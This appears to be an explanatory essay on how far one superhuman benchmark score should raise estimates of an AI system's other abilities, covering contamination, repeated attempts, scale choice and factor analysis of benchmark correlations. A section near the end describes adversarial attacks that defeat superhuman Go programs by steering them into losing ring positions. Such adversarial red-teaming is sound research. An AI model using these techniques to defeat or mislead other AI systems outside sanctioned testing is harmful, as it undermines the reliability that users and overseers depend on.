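# How to revise estimates of an AI system's other abilities after one superhuman result

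## What one superhuman score can and cannot tell an evaluator

A narrow superhuman result is a performance above the best humans on one task or a small family of tasks. An evaluator, the person or organisation that judges what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, must decide how much such a result should change estimates of the system's untested abilities. The answer is very different for two systems ten years apart.

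In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world (Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis 2026) describes AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, a decade before many experts thought it possible. AlphaGo took in a board position and put out a move. It could not read a sentence or play chess, and DeepMind had to build another program, AlphaZero, to cover chess and shogi. Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* says of AlphaGo that it was "nonsense to ask it to do anything else".

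People use GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, for research in mathematics and computer science, as well as for writing software, filling in online forms and drafting legal documents. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 240 apart. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped lower that bound to 186 and also improved a term in a bound on large prime gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) credits discussions with the model for the ideas behind two of its theorems.

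GPT-6 Astra is stronger in some areas than in others. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one number. GPT-6 Astra led overall with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its gains over the previous OpenAI model were also uneven. Its score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 83.0% to 97.6%, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no improvement on a broad index of knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the legal software company Legora measured a gain of nearly 40% on one workflow with financial statements,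 but about 3% on average across all its legal tasks.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still has uneven abilities. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from eleven fields but judged it bad at software engineering.

### Jagged profiles

Percentages from different tests are a poor measure of how uneven a system's abilities are, because they aren't adjusted for differences in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 53.3% on FrontierCode Main, a coding test. Its AutomationBench score was the best in OpenAI's comparison, while two Claude models narrowly beat it on FrontierCode Main.

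Human performance offers a common yardstick. A jagged profile is a set of abilities that are very uneven when measured against human levels. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into arithmetic. They take the system's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average:

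z = (x − μ) / σ

On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 (z = 1.99), which puts it in the top 3% of the human group. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The same model scored 41% (z = −1.02), which puts it around the bottom 16%. The mathematics baseline consists of strong competitors and the puzzle baseline of more ordinary adults, so comparing both scores against one population would probably show a wider gap between them.

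People are jagged too, since nobody is equally good at everything. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system with the average of many people, and call it smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern. A profile also goes out of date. The deficit disappeared in the next version, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 2.29 on the contest and 0.47 on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues use them only to demonstrate the method.

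Some writers use "jagged" for unevenness within a single ability. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes models that answer one prompt correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, with equal confidence. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) also studies failures on particular inputs within one task. Such unevenness affects how far to trust an average score, whereas a jagged profile describes differences between abilities.

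Some of those differences are hard to test. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's newest model to rebuild a famous literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect this problem.

### From one score to another ability

The evaluator has seen a system's high score on task A and wants to estimate another ability, B, which is untested. The evaluator already had an estimate of B, based on what similar systems can do, and has to decide how much the score should change it.

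An ability is the level a system would show over many fresh and fair trials. A score is one measurement of that ability, and it depends on the choice of questions, luck and the marking rule. The marking rule alone can change the score greatly. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports results on 120 legal tasks. In a typical task, the model reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports on the clauses that a change of owner would trigger. The best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual marking criteria but met every criterion on only 14.2% of the tasks.

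Suppose many earlier systems have taken a theorem-proving test and a contract-review test, and that each test has an average score of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. A new system scores 80 on theorems, three standard deviations above average, and has not yet taken the contract test. The evaluator's prior estimate of its contract score, made before seeing the theorem result, was 50, give or take 10. The posterior estimate is the evaluator's estimate after taking the theorem result into account.

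The correlation between the two tests links them. It is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores move together. At 0, a high theorem score is no reason to predict a high contract score; at 1, the theorem score fixes the contract score exactly. Suppose that among the earlier systems it was 0.6, and that scores follow the usual bell curve. The prediction for contracts then keeps 0.6 of the new system's 30-point lead:

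50 + 0.6 × 30 = 68

The margin of uncertainty also shrinks, but only from 10 points to 8. The evaluator can now be about 99% sure that the system is better than average at contracts. The chance that it also reaches 80 there is still small, but it has risen from about one in 700 to about one in 15.

The fall from 80 to 68 is an example of regression toward the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by less extreme ones. This also happens when the same test is repeated. If 90% of the variation in theorem scores reflects real differences in ability and the rest is noise, the best forecast for a second attempt is 77. That forecast is lower because part of the first score was luck, not because the system got worse. The forecast for contracts falls further because some of the lead also came from skills that only theorems need.

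Psychologists have a standard way to separate the part of a test score that carries over to other tests from the part that does not. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes how Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed one underlying quantity to explain this. Such a general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The residual is the part of a score that the general factor does not predict.

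In the invented example, suppose theorem scores correlate 0.8 with the general factor, contract scores correlate 0.75 with it, and the two tests share nothing else. The product of these figures is the 0.6 correlation between the tests. The evaluator should expect about 19 points of the 30-point lead on theorems to come from the general factor and about 11 to be residual. Only the general part supports a higher estimate for contracts. For this purpose, AlphaGo's lead over Lee Sedol was all residual, so it gave no reason to raise estimates of its other abilities.

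### Deep and contingent explanations

The correlation of 0.6 describes earlier systems, and whether it holds for the new one depends on why their scores rose together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve each skill in turn.

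Benchmark tables look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Suppose a developer releases a better model each year. In the deep world, its mathematics, coding and legal scores rise because the one ability behind them has risen. In the contingent world, they rise because the company had a bigger budget and spent more on each. Anyone who calculates correlations from the published scores will find a strong general factor either way. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a formal model in which every benchmark measures its own ability and no two abilities correlate. That model predicts zero correlation between benchmarks, so it does not describe the contingent world, where developers' spending produces real, positive correlations.

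Krakauer makes a similar distinction in psychology between a general factor as a statistical regularity and as a cause. The regularity can arise without the cause, for instance if different tests draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes, or if separate abilities help one another to develop. In language models, it can also arise because they train on much of the same text, later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and laboratories optimise for benchmarks they know about. Epoch AI also notes in its analysis of benchmark correlations that general capability rises with release date and training compute.

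After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern that separated models good at long computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude, and Anthropic was known to concentrate on coding. Epoch AI rightly treats this as only a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because the pattern was on the border of statistical significance. The mathematics deficit has since disappeared. In OpenAI's own table, Claude Fable 5 scores 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, ahead of the 83.0% of OpenAI's previous model. The scores don't show whether Anthropic worked on mathematics specifically or the improvement came from general progress.

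OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra has the same ambiguity. The AutomationBench score more than doubled, from 18.1% to 41.4%, in the release that set the mathematics record. A general gain in ability could explain the increase, but so could the "targeted training for professional environments" that OpenAI describes.

A cleaner test would check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follow the general factor. Epoch AI proposes this test but sees two obstacles. First, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Second, benchmarks on which top models do badly tend to attract attention, which skews the sample.

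An evaluator should draw different conclusions from the same data in the two worlds. In the deep world, 68 is a fair estimate for contracts. In the contingent world, the estimate depends on whether the developer also worked on contracts. If it did, that work is the evidence, and the theorem record adds little. If it did not, the estimate should stay near 50 or even drop, because the correlation came from earlier systems whose developers worked on both skills. Fewer developers have probably worked on an ability that nobody has tested, so estimates of it based on correlations between popular benchmarks are likely to be too high.

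An evaluator who thinks the two worlds equally likely, and knows of no work on contracts, arrives at an estimate of 59 with a margin of about 13 points, up from 10 points before the record. A spectacular score can therefore raise an evaluator's estimate of a system's other abilities and also make that estimate less certain.

### The order of the work

The evaluator should first check that the score is valid, since a lucky or contaminated score gives no basis for extrapolation. The evaluator should then choose a reference class, the population of systems used to estimate how abilities correlate. A superhuman score would suggest skill with contracts if that population were general language models, but not if it were Go programs. Finally, the evaluator should find out how the developer trained the winning skill and whether that training was likely to improve other abilities.

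The calculation comes after these steps because the formula produces an estimate even when the correlation is wrong. The result, and especially its margin of uncertainty, helps the evaluator decide which further tests are worth running. How to act on the final estimate depends on the consequences of erring in each direction. A company that overestimates a model's contract work gets bad contracts, while a regulator that underestimates its ability to attack computer networks may not get another chance to test it.

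## Checking what the record score measures

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Each author spent a few weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) gives 6.3%, a difference of less than one problem.

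The launch score and the record come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Before then, some right answers were probably marked wrong. But the revision affected only 19 of the original 50 problems, too few to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. A score of 97.6% means the model solved 40 of those 41. If the 41 problems were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the model's long-run success rate could plausibly be as low as 87%.

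### Problems the model may have seen

A model that saw a problem in training may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use at the time, along with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-out problems. Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. The check no longer works for GPT-6 Astra because it missed only one problem, which is too few to compare the two sets.

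Fresh questions are a better check. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen older flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that set, and the previous model's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole drop. GPT-6 Astra still scored far higher than its predecessor, but its perfect score is a poor guide to how it handles new software.

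Familiarity with the type of test can also raise a model's score, even if every question is new. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a small open mathematics model and several versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. The improved versions led the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave each model one solved example and trained it on the test questions, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer. The gap almost disappeared, which suggests that most of the 27 points came from familiarity with the task. However, versions that had been trained on the output of a much stronger model kept a lead. An outside evaluator usually can't retrain a commercial model, but can change the format of the questions and see whether the score holds.

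Some problems have shortcuts that their authors missed. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. Pantone told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. For that problem, at least, the model seems to have used the skill the test was meant to measure.

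### Attempts, budgets, tools and human help

On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If every task had the same 88% chance of success and the attempts were independent, four attempts would have solved 99.98%. The actual figure is lower because the failures cluster on a few hard tasks. Users benefit from the extra attempts only if they can recognise a correct answer; otherwise, the 88.0% is the relevant score. The announcement that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem also combined attempts by different models at different times, as 量子位 explains.

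Spending more money can also raise a score. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, gave each system ten problems and 24 hours to solve them without human input. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888.

Adamczewski and Bloom fixed such conditions in advance in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none. The test software used too low a price for GPT-6 Astra, so the model's failed attempts actually cost about $550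 each. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third solution because it had cost $405, which was over the limit. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, the model brought its total to five, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test.

Access to tools can raise a score more than repeated runs do. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled many runs on the easier FrontierMath problems. Its report *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* says that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, solved 14 such problems.

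Even the software that connects a model to a test, often called a harness, can change the result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for the previous model. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions, while the higher one is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's own software.

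Human help is harder for outsiders to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only ten came with their prompts. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do alone should ask for the full exchange with the model, since a mathematician's hint may have supplied the decisive idea.

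### Which humans

Whether a result is "superhuman" depends on which people the system is compared with. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves on 96% of levels. It therefore beat a typical successful player but may not have beaten the best humans, so this is not yet a narrow superhuman result by the definition used here.

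Epoch AI describes the difficulty of Tier 4 problems by how long they would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics, from several hours to several days. A single mathematician probably couldn't solve 40 of the 41 at that pace, because they span too many branches, but a group with one specialist for each branch might. The record is superhuman in breadth, but each problem's author had already solved it.

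### Correcting for luck

Even a score that passes these checks depends partly on luck. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, solved six problems in each of two runs on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four both times.

The earlier forecast that a theorem score of 80 would fall to 77 on a second attempt used a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s. It discounts a score according to the test's reliability, r, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability:

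estimated true level = r × score + (1 − r) × population mean

The estimate of a system's true level is a weighted average of its score and the evaluator's prior estimate, which is the mean of comparable systems. If the score's reliability is 0.8, noise accounts for 20% of the variance, and the score gets four times the weight of the mean. For a score 4 standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 standard deviations above it.

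If the distributions are bell-shaped, the estimate of 3.2 has an uncertainty of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 standard deviations, so the true level probably lies between 2.4 and 4.0. The discount grows with the score, from 0.2 for a system 1 standard deviation above the mean to 0.8 for the record-holder.

Repeated runs help estimate reliability, but they only reveal noise that changes from run to run. A leaked answer raises the score every time, so it makes the test look more reliable than it is. The choice of population also matters, because an evaluator who shrinks a 2026 model's score toward the average of 2023 models will correct far too much.

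### The best of many results

Kelley's formula assumes that nobody picked the score because it was high. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a system and publishes only the best result. The average of the 20 would be close to their true level, but the highest would exceed that level by about 1.87 noise standard deviations on average, where one noise standard deviation is the typical swing between repeated runs. The expected overstatement is 0.56 noise standard deviations for the better of two results, 1.16 for the best of five and 2.51 for the best of 100.

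On a 41-problem test, a system with an even chance of solving each problem has a true level of 50%, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Its best score in 20 runs would be around 65%.

In the example with reliability 0.8, one standard deviation of noise is √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations of the scores. If the score of 4 was the best of 20 runs, the evaluator should first subtract 1.87 × 0.45 = 0.84, leaving 3.16. The 3.16 then needs less shrinking than a single score would, because the best of 20 runs varies less from batch to batch than a single run does. The final estimate is about 3.0, compared with 3.2 if the score had come from a single run. If the 20 runs share some of their noise, the evaluator should subtract less.

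OpenAI notes that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons. On ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across the six effort settings. The highest score was less than two points above the average, so reporting the maximum made little difference there. It would matter more on a noisy test with many settings.

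Developers can also choose which problems to report. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that AI successes in mathematics are public while most failures are not. OpenAI's 372 problems came from about 4,000 that the model attempted, according to Leech and colleagues. That is a success rate of 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which makes the rate for full solutions about 6%. The result is still extraordinary, but an evaluator who saw only the 372 papers could easily have imagined a much higher rate.

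### How far ahead depends on the scale

A score of "4 standard deviations above the mean" depends on the scale as well as the system. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI scores usually rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Someone who gets six out of ten answers right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but is not 50% better.

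The three most recent models in this comparison show how much the scale matters. The percentages come from OpenAI's table and the index values from Lee. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, a common way to spread out percentages near 0 and 100.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Tier 4 in log-odds | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 | 166 |
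| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 2.0 | 164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 1.6 | 162 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is twice as large as Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in percentage points, and more than four times as large in log-odds. On the index, the two leads are equal. The index covers many other benchmarks, but the percentage-point and log-odds columns use the same Tier 4 results, so they differ only because of the scale.

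The choice of scale also changes the result of Kelley's formula. OpenAI's table has Tier 4 scores for four other models. GPT-6 Astra is 2.1 standard deviations above their average in percentages and 4.5 in log-odds. With a reliability of 0.8, its estimated true level would be 1.7 standard deviations above the average in percentages and 3.6 in log-odds. Four models are a very small population, but adding more would not show which scale is right.

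A composite index does not solve the problem. Epoch AI assumes that an S-shaped curve converts a model's general capability into its score on each benchmark, and the distances between models depend on that curve. Lewis points out that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the data about equally well. Elo ratings, used in chess and Go, have a firmer meaning because a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, but that meaning applies only to contests. A chess program that never loses to a human has an enormous rating advantage, partly because it never makes a clear mistake, but nobody can say how many times "better at chess" it is.

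Lewis's most striking case is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was a little more than one doubling.

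An evaluator has to choose a scale, but should check whether another reasonable scale would change the conclusion. The record score also has to be on the same scale as the earlier scores used to link it to another ability.

A score is also less informative near a test's maximum. Epoch AI now calls Tier 4 saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Two systems could each solve all 41 problems and still differ greatly on harder ones. Scores of zero can hide differences too. On the Erdős conjectures, four models tied at 0%, although three of them had scored between 83.0% and 87.8% on Tier 4.

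GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős conjectures, though people describe both as research mathematics. Every Tier 4 problem has an answer its author already knew. No one who tried the Erdős conjectures had settled them, and the model also had to write its proof in Lean, an attempt that can fail even when the argument is right. The Tier 4 record is strong evidence of skill at hard questions with known, checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about whether the model can settle famous open problems.

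### Losing positions in a superhuman game

Elo ratings assume that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first should usually beat the third. Superhuman Go programs violate this assumption badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

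The adversary's main strategy is to steer the game until KataGo's stones form a large ring. KataGo fails to protect the ring, and the adversary captures all of it. The same adversary beat other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several programs consistently without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the improved program defended well against the original adversary. A newly trained adversary then won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, and another won 91% with an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones. The developer added those attacks to the training too, but a new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even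 when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

In the second repair, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final program rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a different type of neural network to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect that these programs are vulnerable because they learn by playing against copies of themselves, which share their blind spots.

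KataGo is superhuman in the positions that arise when both sides try to play good Go, but it can lose in positions that a novice could learn to handle in minutes. Its match record therefore measures something narrower than skill at Go. The average win rate is still the right figure for predicting a game against a professional who plays normally. If someone stands to gain from making a system fail, the evaluator also needs results from people who have deliberately searched for positions where it loses.

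## Measuring how strongly AI abilities go together

A record score that survives these checks is evidence about the target ability, the untested one, only if the two abilities tend to go together. Correlation is the usual measure of this, but the correlation between any two abilities depends on the reference class. Chess is a good example.

### Chess in people and machines

In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined many earlier studies of chess players. They found that chess skill correlated 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and about as strongly with short-term memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge. A correlation of 0.24 implies that a player three standard deviations above average at chess should be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in reasoning, ahead of roughly three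 quarters of other players. Such a player is probably bright, but the chess rating is only weak evidence of exceptional reasoning.

Among ranked players the correlation was only 0.14. ACSH's *Chess Success* quotes the researchers' explanation that upper-level players "represent a winnowed distribution of cognitive ability", meaning they are all fairly bright and differ less from one another. The size of the drop is consistent with this explanation. If ranked players varied half as much in ability as players in general, and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.24 would fall to about 0.12. An evaluator who compares only the best AI systems will also find weaker correlations than one who compares the whole population.

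The correlation also depends on which other ability is measured. Chess skill correlated 0.35 with numerical ability but only 0.13 with visuospatial ability, even though the latter seems closer to chess. Results for chess also don't apply to all games. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, players' rank in a video game correlated 0.44 with their score on a reasoning test, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.60.

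Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests. They say this is because brighter people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, so the correlation is no evidence that chess makes people brighter.

Among chess engines, the correlation between chess strength and the ability to read a contract is undefined. Every engine scores zero at reading contracts, so the formula for the correlation would divide by zero. If an evaluator added language models to the sample, the correlation would probably be negative, because the engines would have the highest chess scores but still score zero at reading contracts. For a general language model, the natural reference class is other general language models, and among them almost every pair of abilities correlates.

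### Working out a correlation

Suppose eight language models have taken three tests. Models A to D came out two years before models E to H.

| Model | Generation | Theorems | Coding | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| B | Old | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| C | Old | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| D | Old | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| E | New | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| F | New | 80 | 68 | 60 |
| G | New | 60 | 72 | 60 |
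| H | New | 60 | 56 | 80 |

The average on each test is 50. To correlate two tests, the evaluator multiplies each model's distance from the average on one test by its distance on the other, adds up the products, and divides by the largest total they could have reached:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Model A is 10 points below average on both theorems and contracts, so the product of its two distances from average is 100. The eight products add up to 3,200. The squared distances add up to 4,000 on each test, so the correlation is 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.80. Coding correlates 0.92 with theorems and 0.80 with contracts. A correlation matrix is a grid of these figures for every pair of tests.

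Many AI studies use Spearman's version, which replaces each score with the model's rank before applying the same formula. Using ranks avoids the problem of choosing a scale, but it discards information about how far one model is ahead of another.

Noise in the tests pulls correlations toward zero. To estimate the correlation between the abilities themselves, the evaluator can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.75.

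### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of standardised scores that captures the most variation, called the first component. In the invented table, the weights are 0.59 for theorems, 0.59 for coding and 0.56 for contracts, so the first component is almost a plain average. Each test contributes 1 to a total variation of 3, and the first component captures 2.68 of that (its eigenvalue), or 89%. The other two components have eigenvalues of 0.24 and 0.08.

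A principal component also includes variation specific to individual tests. Factor analysis is designed to separate this out by modeling each score as the general factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a residual. Loadings of 0.96 for theorems, 0.96 for coding and 0.83 for contracts, multiplied in pairs as in the earlier example, reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that comes from the factor. For contracts this is 70%, compared with 84% for the principal component. The lower figure is the better guide for an evaluator because variation specific to one test does not carry over to other abilities.

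Random numbers also produce a largest component, because some columns agree by chance. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for this. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding random ones. For eight models and three tests, the first eigenvalue must exceed about 2.1. The observed value is 2.68, so the researcher keeps the first factor. The second eigenvalue, 0.24, is far too small to keep. By the usual standards, the invented models have one general ability.

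### One strong dimension

Real language models show much the same pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models, with one factor accounting for about two thirds of the variation. Krakauer says the first component typically accounts for 40–60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and used parallel analysis, which kept one factor that explained 75% of the variation.

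Other studies have found more factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. A 2026 study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data. The study that found eight used an older rule that usually keeps more factors than parallel analysis does.

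Epoch AI measured rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that ranks high on a mathematics benchmark will probably also rank high on a coding benchmark, almost as reliably as on another mathematics benchmark.

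The individual correlations are much less certain than the median. Epoch AI required only five shared models per pair of benchmarks. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 1.

In its separate component analysis, Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive, and those for the main benchmarks ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30. The second component, which Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness", is the weak pattern described earlier that sets Claude models apart. GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

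Many scores were missing from that analysis, and Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because a model with an unusual weakness would get an ordinary score if nobody had tested it for that weakness.

### Old and new models in one table

The eight invented models no longer show a general ability when the evaluator separates the two generations. Scores on theorems and contracts have a correlation of exactly 0 among the four old models and among the four new ones. The correlation across all eight is 0.80 only because the new models score 40 points higher on everything. If the evaluator subtracts each generation's average from its models' scores, the first eigenvalue falls from 2.68 to 1.6, well below the threshold set by random data.

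Suppose another new model scores 90 on theorems. The pooled correlation predicts that it will score 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82 on contracts, but based on the new models alone, the best prediction is their average contracts score, 70.

Krakauer's study of real models shows a similar effect. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived, it captured 64%. But when Krakauer added models one by one to a single pool, the share stayed above 90% and ended at 93%. Pooling makes the newest models look one-dimensional because the pool also contains much weaker ones.

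The 64% is weak evidence that abilities have become less correlated, since random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance. Data from 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks give a firmer result. Removing the trend with release date lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively.

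Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the first component from the scores on five tests and correlating the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor, but the method would produce nearly the same average whether or not the models specialised. Because the five tests had almost equal weights, each model's residuals must add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated 0.59 with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic correlated 0.53 with coding.

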